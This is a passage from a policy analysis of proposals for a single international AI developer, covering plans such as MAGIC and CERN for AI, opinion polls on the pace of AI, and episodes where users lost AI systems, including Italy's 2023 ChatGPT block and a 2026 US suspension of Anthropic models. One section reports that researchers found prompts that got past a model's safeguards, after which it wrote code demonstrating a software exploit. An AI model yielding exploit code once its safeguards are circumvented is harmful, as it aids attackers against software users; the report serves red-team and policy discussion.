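These protections apply to release more than to development. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. MacAskill does not list budgets or the size of training runs among the major decisions, so the United States could presumably push for a more capable model without its allies' consent, as long as it followed a general safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. The allies could then end up refusing to release a finished system.

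### How other plans divide benefits and control

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an international laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, consider a Frontier AI Collaborative that would buy or build AI systems for people the market serves badly. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a European institution that would make AI more trustworthy and help Europe catch up. Only MAGIC would start as the sole developer, though Belfield's partnership might absorb its competitors over time.

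| Plan | What members receive | When | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Profits, votes and advanced chips | No fixed date | Two-thirds of votes, plus six of nine founders in the main proposal |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Scientific results, then economic gains | Science first, general-purpose AI once it is safe | No stated rule |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Affordable access and help in using it | No fixed date | No stated rule |
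| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Access to models, later used chips | After a pilot training run | The US government, after consulting allies |
| CERN for AI (International Center for Future Generations) | Research, models and possibly revenue | Economic gains from the start, frontier models later | A board of member governments |

The order in which MAGIC would deliver benefits could relieve some of the pressure for release. The laboratory would begin with narrow systems for scientific problems, such as finding treatments for cancer or ageing, and share the results with all members after safety checks. It would move on to powerful general-purpose AI only if its systems seemed safe enough. If it could not prove a system safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify who would decide whether a system was safe, which would matter if a minister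 disagreed with the scientists. Early medical successes could also increase the pressure for release by persuading patients that the next system would save them.

People would depend more on a sole developer if they could get less AI elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations outside the joint project. That is about a twentieth of what Belfield estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. MacAskill's limit is 10^27, about 50 times GPT-4's total. Under the higher limit, companies could keep improving and selling fairly capable models, and many customers might hardly notice that the joint project was withholding a better one. Under the lower limit, almost everyone who wanted a new general-purpose model would have to get it from the joint project. Both plans allow the limit to change later, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower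 theirs as training methods improve.

The Collaborative could benefit its members without a new frontier model, by paying companies for access to their existing systems. Its members would mostly want lower prices, support for their own languages and tools that suit local needs. Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would help poor countries much, because people also need education, infrastructure and local businesses that can use the technology. A release six months earlier may therefore do little for a country where few people have reliable internet access. Its government might still demand the release, especially if neighbouring countries already had the model.

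In Belfield's partnership, allies have little formal power but can leave. The United States would probably notify and consult them, then decide for itself. If they were unhappy enough, either because the United States was releasing models too slowly or because it was taking too many risks, they could withdraw and take their money, energy and chip-making equipment with them. Belfield thinks they might be able to build a competing project, though with difficulty, so a threat to leave also raises the possibility of a rival.

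The partnership would also have to keep persuading its members to fund it. Members would pay for one computing cluster and one model, then decide roughly every one to two years whether to fund the next. This protects them from committing a huge sum to a failing project, but a safety delay could easily last beyond the next funding decision. Belfield compares the partnership with the Joint Strike Fighter, an American-led military aircraft programme in which partners' tiers reflect both their financial contributions and their place in the queue. That programme became notorious for delays and overspending, which shows that paying members do not always get the early delivery they want.

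The European plan promises economic results most directly. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, estimate that the institution would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. They suggest that European governments could borrow the money together, but only with a solid repayment plan, so the institution would have to be designed to pay for itself. The later blueprint also requires it to improve Europe's competitiveness and security "from day one", while frontier capabilities may come later. Much of this urgency comes from American competition, but lenders would still expect repayment if that competition disappeared.

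Some of the blueprint's rules would reduce pressure to release powerful models. The institution would first publish its models openly, then license more dangerous ones to approved firms, and finally run the most dangerous ones itself and sell access, so members could earn money from a model without making it available to everyone. National representatives would set strategy but leave daily decisions to managers, partly because governments might otherwise favour their own industries. Juijn and colleagues also want safeguards against companies that would sacrifice trustworthiness for speed.

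Long funding commitments would help too. According to the International Center for Future Generations, members of the original CERN commit to at least seven years of funding, so one disappointing year does not threaten the laboratory. But AI chips last only about four years, so an AI institution would need to replace them well before a seven-year commitment ended. Unless members had paid for the replacements in advance, the institution would have to ask them for more money.

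### How quickly the real Intelsat delivered

The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 made it American policy to establish a commercial satellite system with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable". It also created COMSAT, a private company that would represent the United States and later manage Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. The first satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit eight months later. Intelsat reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

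Intelsat's members received satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to its inventions and technical information, and the right to own ground stations. Each member's companies would also get contracts in proportion to that member's investment, if their price and quality were competitive. European governments mainly wanted access to the technology and a say in running the system. They considered threatening to build a rival, but realised they lacked the technology.

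The hurry came from the United States, which had committed itself to a global system before consulting the other members and had ordered Early Bird before they signed. Its reasons mostly involved competition. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit. The government also wanted to act before the telephone company AT&T built a satellite monopoly and before new undersea cables took away Intelsat's customers. The United States had little fear of losing to the Soviet Union in communications satellites, where the Soviet Union was well behind. Even so, its competitive motives make Intelsat weak evidence that demand alone causes an international project to hurry.

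The United States also turned down what was probably the fastest option because another promised to serve more people. AT&T's proposed satellites used better-developed technology and could have connected rich countries sooner, but they needed expensive ground stations, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. The American government wanted to reach those countries to increase its influence there and keep them from becoming communist, so it chose satellites that stay above one point on the Earth and need simpler ground stations.

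Intelsat's voting rules limited how long its members could delay decisions. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so at least some European countries had to agree. But for decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch for two months, after which the United States and those three countries could go ahead without them.

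MacAskill's draft has no clause like Intelsat's 60-day limit, so four founders could block a release indefinitely under his main proposal. Governments negotiating a real treaty might well add one. If they copied the 60 days, a safety team that needed eighteen months would have to persuade almost everyone to wait.

In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. Their voting shares probably still influenced the bargaining, since everyone knew what would happen if talks failed, but vote counts would not have shown who gave way to whom. The American government also applied pressure outside the votes, pressing AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites to new cables wherever either would work. A similar private conversation about an AI release would not appear in a founding document.

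The American advantage did not last. After members replaced the interim agreements in 1973, no country could hold more than 40 percent of the votes, and Intelsat had to tolerate some regional systems. It kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade, but began competing with domestic systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. Members shared service under its monopoly for several years without agreeing to depend on one supplier permanently.

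### When a promise becomes pressure to release

Promising members money puts less pressure on a joint project to release a new model if it already has others to sell. Suppose a project earns $300 billion a year from existing models, and a new one would raise that to $400 billion. Holding back the new model for a year would cost the members $100 billion. If the project had no other products, the same delay would cost them the full $400 billion. A sole developer also loses less by waiting than a company with rivals would, because its customers cannot switch to a better model in the meantime.

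Existing models may be enough to provide a finance ministry with its dividend and a school with a good tutor, but they would not satisfy patients waiting for a new cure. A project that had promised its members a cure for cancer could not easily offer them cheaper chips instead.

Promises to countries that have stopped training frontier models carry a further risk, because those countries could start again. Suppose a medium-sized country gave up its AI programme in return for access and a share of profits, but after three years it has received neither and its voters are angry. Under MacAskill's treaty, the country would lose its AI-related trade if it restarted the programme. But a country that has received few benefits has less to lose, and if several countries restart together, they can trade with one another. So if the developer ignores demand for long enough, it could again face the rivals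 that the monopoly was supposed to remove.

Early benefits from safer systems could make a long delay easier to sustain. A country that already relies on the project's medical tools, earns a regular income from its shares and sells AI products abroad would lose all of this by breaking the agreement, so it would have good reason to wait for the next model even if it complained about the delay.

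## Surveys and votes on the pace of AI

Polls show little sign that the public wants AI sooner. Most Americans say it is moving too fast, and very few say it is moving too slowly. This is some evidence against the idea that citizens would push a sole developer to hurry. But most polls are about AI in general, and someone who wants it to slow down may still want a particular product as soon as it exists.

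### How many people want more speed

AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that another 27 percent said the pace was about right.

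Other pollsters find even fewer people who think AI is advancing too slowly. In February 2026, 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right and only 2 percent said it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. Another 16 percent were not sure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three answers, which may explain part of the difference. In YouGov's polls, 2 percent said "too slowly" in early May and 1 percent did at the end of the month.

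People have not become more positive about AI over the past year. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The figures a year earlier were 50 and 10 percent. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults in the same month, shows falling optimism about what AI will do for the economy, productivity and jobs.

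Many people also support measures much stronger than a slight slowdown. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. A neutral pollster might have got lower figures, but the Pew and AP-NORC results point the same way.

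Few of these people seem to care enough about AI to change how they vote. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

A small group that cares a great deal could have more influence than a large one that doesn't. Suppose a country has a million voters, of whom 640,000 want AI to slow down, but only one in a hundred of those would change their vote over it. Another 20,000 have a relative with a disease that a withheld model might help to cure, and half of them would change their vote to get the model released. A minister would then lose 6,400 votes by releasing the model and 10,000 by withholding it, even though polls would show 64% of voters wanting AI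 to slow down.

### How countries differ

A joint project would have to satisfy the citizens of several countries, who do not all put the same weight on caution. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between invented proposals with randomly varied features, to measure how much each feature affected their choices.

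Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation in AI. The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules and whether the rules would be national or international.

Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. The goal mattered about four times as much as who wrote the rules or whether they were international. Both proposals had the same goal in about 43 percent of the pairs, so the 12-point figure understates how often people chose safety over the other goal. When the goals differed, people chose safety roughly 60 percent of the time.

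The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, somewhat weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China the result leaned towards safety but was not statistically significant. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about technology-driven growth because their countries have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of economic development.

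In a project like the one in MacAskill's draft treaty, the three countries with the most cautious citizens would all be founders, while Brazil, India and South Africa could only join later or benefit without joining. If their governments followed public opinion, some of those three would probably be more willing than Germany or the United Kingdom to give the United States the extra votes it would need to release a model.

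The countries also differ over international control. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules. A joint project might therefore find it hard to tell voters in the two leading AI countries that they must wait because other governments are not ready.

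### Who is less worried about speed

Younger adults are slightly more comfortable than older adults with the pace of AI, though not with AI itself. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 28 percent of adults under 45 said AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18 percent of older adults. A majority of every age group said it was moving too quickly. Gallup found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 36 percent in 2025 to 47 percent in 2026.

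In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 32 percent of those aged 65 or over took a negative view of AI, compared with 53 percent of those under 30. The groups were small (290 and 222 people), but the gap is too large to be sampling error. These results give limited support to Bostrom's argument that old people have more reason to want an early launch. Older people are less negative about AI, but they are also less likely to be satisfied with its speed, and hardly anyone of any age asks for faster development.

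In the same Annenberg survey, 34 percent of heavy AI users took a negative view of AI, compared with 47 percent of light users and 46 percent of non-users. Even among heavy users, only 23 percent took a positive view. These figures don't show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it often.

Americans' use of AI grew rapidly in 2025, but their concern about it stayed about the same, which suggests that using AI does not make people much keener on it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that between April and November 2025, the share of American adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 percent, and daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 percent. A sole developer could therefore have far more users than companies have today without facing a public that wanted faster progress.

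Income and social position may matter more than age. Lundgren and Tallberg found that highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation, as everyone else did, but less strongly. Ministers, senior officials and business leaders mostly belong to this group, so the people who negotiate with a joint project might push harder for speed than the average citizen would.

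Surveys provide little information about people with serious illnesses, who perhaps have the best reason to want AI soon. Pollsters routinely record age, party and education, but rarely ask respondents whether they are ill. Seriously ill people are also a small part of any national sample. A survey of 2,000 adults might include 20 with a disease that affects 1 percent of adults, which is far too few for a reliable estimate of what they want.

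### What people choose when caution has a price

People who say AI is moving too fast may not have considered the drawbacks of slowing it down, so some surveys include a drawback in the question and have people choose. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of people in Gallup's 2025 survey wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development if it meant fewer rules.

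The AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies in June 2026 and included arguments against regulation in its questions. It published the results in *The AI Safety Majority*. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) summarises the opponents' view that early rules would sacrifice economic gains and let China get ahead, and the reply that the AI abilities that speed up drug discovery also make biological weapons easier to build.

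| Survey | First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful systems | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
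| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Regulation that strengthens safety | Regulation that strengthens innovation | about 60% | about 40% |

The result in the last row is much closer than the others. One reason is that the other surveys mostly offered a choice between safety and few or no rules, while both of Lundgren and Tallberg's options were forms of regulation. Their sample also included countries where people are keener on AI. Some participants paid little attention, and careless answers pull results towards an even split. But the closer result may also mean that many people value innovation when they can have it without giving up regulation altogether.

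In the final choice in the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters wanted standards, but by three to one they did not want to stop more powerful systems altogether. A joint project might keep their support if it took an extra year to meet a published standard, but might lose it if it held back a model indefinitely.

The risk of slowing AI that American politicians mention most often is losing the lead to China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. This argument for speed would not apply to a sole developer, and the result suggests that it already fails to persuade many voters.

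None of these questions is about accepting more risk in exchange for something people personally want, such as a treatment for their own illness. Lundgren and Tallberg told participants beforehand about benefits such as productivity and economic growth, but the choices mentioned only "technological innovation in AI". The choices covered the workplace, policing and warfare but not medicine, where the case for speed is strongest.

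Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to presenting a medical trade-off. Even if AI were more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81 percent of respondents would want both to read them, and only 3 percent would want AI alone. This shows how much people value human oversight, but the most popular option required no sacrifice, since patients would get the AI's opinion as well as a doctor's.

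Without such experiments, an important part of the formal models remains untested. In Jones's model, people should accept much more danger for longer lives than for higher incomes. If they do, polls about growth and innovation will underestimate support for releasing a system that could cure diseases. A promised cure would make less difference if Häggström is right that most people would refuse even a small risk of catastrophe.

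Some evidence suggests that people care more about cures than about most other benefits of AI. In Anthropic's Public Record survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, 48 percent placed curing disease among their top three hopes for AI, and 44 percent chose putting safety before growth as one of the best ways to ensure that AI benefits people. Those answers are compatible, and the survey had no question about how many years people would wait for a cure if waiting made the technology safer.

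### Benefits that people do not expect

People who do not expect AI to produce a cure have no reason to blame a developer for withholding one. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) find that 39 percent of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of the Anthropic staff who answered. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used it.

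The two surveys took place in August 2026 and had 10,980 and 1,334 respondents. Park's Korean-language summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), explains some differences that make the comparison less exact. Only the public, not staff, could answer "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues left out the 12 to 21 percent who did so on each question. The public sample also came from a volunteer online panel, so it did not include people who do not use the internet.

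The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but differed about what it would do next, including in their own jobs. Working adults expected AI to be able to do an average of 28 percent of their work by 2030, while Anthropic staff expected 75 percent. When Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, the median adult's answers implied American growth of 5.4 percent in 2030 and the median employee's implied 17.1 percent. If growth without AI would be about 2 percent, the median employee's answers imply more than four times as much extra growth as the median adult's, so the employee would see a delay in AI as a much larger loss.

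The people most aware of a lost benefit might therefore be the sole developer's own staff, who would know what their unreleased model could do. They might press their managers to release it before the public knew about it. Member governments would learn of its abilities next, through briefings and votes, so the first demands for release could come privately from people with direct influence over the decision.

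Public expectations can also change quickly. Park reports that when the pollster repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery to be possible by 2030 had risen to 44 percent. Some people already expect much more. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 49 percent thought someone would develop AI with expert-level abilities within two years.

Higher expectations of AI would not necessarily lead people to demand faster release, because they can increase fear as well as hope. Among both workers in general and Anthropic staff, those who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, describes a similar split in an October poll of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. People who expect to lose their jobs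 while shareholders take the profits have little reason to want a faster release, however impressive the model is.

### What people do

More than a billion people use AI, and many of them presumably say it is moving too fast. In the United States, roughly one adult in four uses chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), yet most adults think AI is advancing too quickly. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, what people say they want, and revealed preferences, what their behaviour shows they want. Most Americans' stated preference is for less AI for now, but their behaviour shows that they value the AI they already have.

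One way to measure that value is to ask people how much money they would need to give something up. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) found that American users of generative AI wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month, or about $97 billion a year across all users. Individual amounts could vary widely, and a few people who depend on AI for their work could raise the average considerably.

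The $98 is the payment a user would need to give up every generative AI tool at once. A user who lost only one company's chatbot would need less, because they could switch to another. If a sole developer withdrew its model, the loss would fall between the two, depending on how good the alternatives were. The figure is a poor guide to what users would lose if a new model were delayed, because they would keep the tools they already had. Someone who would need $98 to give up AI might accept $5 to wait a month for a better version. No comparable estimate exists for such a delay.

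A person can consistently want slower AI development and object to losing an AI tool. An accountant might worry that AI will eliminate half the jobs in her profession within ten years, yet use a chatbot to finish her work by five o'clock. If she stops using it, the industry will move just as fast and she will get home later. She can reasonably support a law that slows everyone down and keep using AI until it passes. She might oppose the law if it took away the chatbot she already has, because she is worried about the next ten years of progress.

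Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science research, told Wiblin in an interview that people are willing to let AI help with daily chores but have persistent worries about its effect on society. Anthropic interviewed users of its model Claude in 159 countries for *What 81,000 people want from AI* and found hope and alarm in the same individuals. An Israeli lawyer liked that AI saved time reviewing contracts but feared losing the ability to read without it. All the participants already used Claude, so they were probably keener on AI than the average person.

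People can also act on their views of AI by voting. Unlike a poll answer, a vote against building a data centre has consequences. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major American political races as the 2026 midterm elections approached.

A town's vote against a data centre would not show that its residents are willing to go without AI. They might only be worried about higher local electricity bills. A data centre's benefits reach users everywhere, so a town can reject one and go on using chatbots that run on computers in another state. Its residents give up little except local jobs and tax revenue.

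If enough towns voted against data centres, they could slow AI development even though no voter intended to give up a service. A sole developer would also need data centres, and would have fewer places to build them if member states faced the same opposition. Residents could then press governments to stop construction while users pressed them to provide more AI. The residents might often win, because electricity bills are easier to notice than a year's delay in a discovery.

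### How opinion might change once a system exists

Polls on the pace of AI cannot show how people would react if they knew that a finished and useful system was waiting for release. Respondents have to imagine what is moving too fast, which might be school cheating, job losses or superintelligence. If they heard that a developer had a working model and a promising treatment for a common cancer, they would have something much more specific to think about, and patients could calculate what they might lose with each month of testing.

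News that a developer was holding back a valuable product could also make people more cautious. The developer would presumably explain that the product was dangerous, and the sacrifice would make the warning more believable. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier, less predictable and more likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. They expect opinion to change as people experience AI's effects, and compare it with opinion on nuclear power, which responds strongly to prominent events. A long delay could become popular after a serious accident during testing, or hard to defend after a patient recovers during a trial.

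Trust in whoever made the decision would also matter. Today's polls measure opinion about an industry of competing companies, and some people may want it to slow down because they think those companies are careless. If governments replaced the companies with one developer that they oversaw, those people might drop their objection and ask for its products sooner. Others might trust a single powerful institution even less. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent of respondents trusted neither main American party to handle AI well.

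Researchers could test some of this by telling one random group that a system able to treat a fatal disease might exist in five years, and another that it already exists but needs two more years of safety tests. Some participants in each group would learn that hospitals in a neighbouring country already had it. Everyone would then choose how long to wait at several levels of catastrophic risk. A large difference between the groups would suggest that today's support for caution depends on the benefits being distant. But the treatment would be imaginary, and people whose relatives were waiting for a real one might answer differently.

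## When people lose an AI system they already use

Several times since 2023, people have lost a working AI system almost overnight. Their behaviour afterwards is better evidence of how hard users would press a developer than poll answers, because poll respondents have to imagine how they would feel about waiting for AI. These withdrawals are useful natural experiments because users already know what the system does for them and the loss has an exact date, so researchers can compare behaviour just before and just after it. If only one country loses access, neighbouring countries provide a baseline, since other events that week probably affected them too.

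### Italy's block on ChatGPT

In March 2023, a flaw in ChatGPT let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. OpenAI fixed it, but Italy's data protection authority decided the company was breaking privacy law. One objection was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models. On 30 March the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and a day later OpenAI cut off Italian users. The company had 20 days to report its remedies and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide sales.

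Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the block suits research because the regulator acted to protect privacy, not in response to any effect of ChatGPT on the economy, and gave firms no warning that would have let them prepare.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked for the effect on programmers by following 1,786 users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished version of a program on a given day fell from 2.4 to 1.2 percent. The drop lasted two working days. Users who listed no organisation showed no clear change.

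The halving amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing on each of the two days, because only about 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation and programmers rarely publish finished versions. Broader measures of these users' activity did not clearly change.

A later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), reached a different conclusion. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and used several new measures of output. The block had no significant effect on Italian programmers' overall output. Less experienced users, meaning those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. For two working days they were about 10 percent more likely to produce anything, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced users produced about as much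 as before but resolved fewer reported problems, although the evidence for that drop is weak.

One explanation is that ChatGPT was often wrong about code in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and people shown those answers missed the errors 39 percent of the time. A beginner could easily have spent an afternoon trying to fix code that would never work. ChatGPT may also have distracted programmers. AI now programs far better, so a similar block today would probably hurt programmers much more.

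Italian programmers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine, yet the larger study found little sign of lost output. Complaints reflect what users believe they have lost, which may be quite different from their actual loss. Officials could not have checked this during the block, because the larger study came out more than a year later. The only evidence available at the time was the first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, dated 20 April 2023, which estimated that output had halved.

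Some Italians got around the block. Google's index of searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, rose by 52 points on its 100-point scale on the first working day, then fell back over the next three. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9 percent over the week. People who evade a block have less reason to campaign against it, so evasion probably reduced the political pressure. People would also get around a sole developer's block if it still served a neighbouring country, but a VPN would not help them if the developer withdrew the model worldwide.

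### Why exposed firms lost value

Investors reacted more strongly than the programmers' output would suggest. Bertomeu and colleagues paired 228 listed Italian firms with 228 similar firms elsewhere in the European Union and in the United Kingdom. They counted a firm as exposed if ChatGPT could do or assist with much of the work in its industry. These firms were mainly in information and professional services. During the block, exposed Italian firms' shares did 8.7 percentage points worse than those of their foreign matches, after adjusting for the performance of less exposed Italian firms. Young firms and small firms also lost about 7 points compared with older and larger ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change.

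Losing ChatGPT for a month cannot explain a fall of that size, because a company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about half a percent of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Share prices also did not recover in the two months after the service returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors still feared further regulation. If so, a short withdrawal can do lasting damage by making people doubt they can rely on a system.

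Bertomeu and colleagues tested whether exposed firms react more to bad news about Italy. They found no similar fall in August 2022, when the credit-rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt. Unrelated bad news about Italian technology firms in April 2023 could still have caused some of the fall.

Their results for financial analysts are more convincing because they compare people studying the same firm. Analysts in Italy became 10.9 percent less likely than foreign analysts to issue a forecast in a given month. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues later used software that detects AI-written text and found that the Italian analysts had used AI less during the block.

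### How Italy got ChatGPT back

The best-known complaint came from Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, who called ChatGPT a work tool that many young people and companies were using and warned that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe. He objected to losing a useful tool and feared competition from users in other countries, not between AI developers, so a sole developer could face the same complaint.

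Service returned on 28 April, four weeks after it stopped. OpenAI added age checks to exclude children under 13 and gave people a way to object to the use of their personal data for training. The regulator therefore got real changes before it relented, and nothing in the terms suggests that Salvini's complaint weakened them. France, Spain and Germany announced investigations that month, so the regulator also had reason to believe that others shared its concerns. Most observers expected ChatGPT to come back, though nobody had set a date, and this expectation may have kept the protests from growing.

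### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government's action in June 2026 affected far more people. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users since April. On 9 June, it launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organisations access for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

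At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export-control law that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair legal process, but objected that a minor flaw did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

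Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software weaknesses and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that older and weaker models could identify the same weaknesses. Its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists eight models that could produce the same demonstration, including some from competitors.

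The government eased the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June, it cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that neither model needed an export licence any longer. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it disappeared. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

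### Who wanted the models back

Cybersecurity professionals organised fastest. On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The signers complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (The Next Web, *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*). They included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Two days later, the letter had nearly 150 signatures (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

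These people could say exactly what they had lost. Their work is to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers use them, and the order had removed the best tool for it. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and wrote that they involved prompts for defensive work. She argued that any fix would also make the model less useful to defenders.

Much of their argument was still about rivals. The signers warned that the order put American leadership in AI at risk, and other researchers said Chinese developers and state-backed hackers were unlikely to give up similar tools. Some of this worry would go away if there were only one developer, since no foreign company could offer an equivalent model, but criminals and hostile governments would still have older models. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that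 defenders must assume attackers have frontier models or earlier ones that are almost as powerful. Defenders would therefore want the sole developer's newest model for protection, even if nobody could match it.

One Fable 5 customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a judge to cancel the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that the claim was plausible because the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and had for years advised companies that using software over the internet did not count as an export.

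The European Commission's complaint was milder. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that the new models offered significant benefits, including for cyber-defence, but also raised serious security concerns. He wanted any emergency measures not to discriminate against partner countries (Euronews, 2026). So the Commission asked mainly for equal treatment, and a suspension that applied equally to Americans might have satisfied it.

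French politicians were angrier. Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.", according to a commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The commentary objects that the order cut off French and British defenders of critical infrastructure but not American criminals. European experts quickly began discussing how to avoid depending on the United States. The Decoder reports that some called for huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

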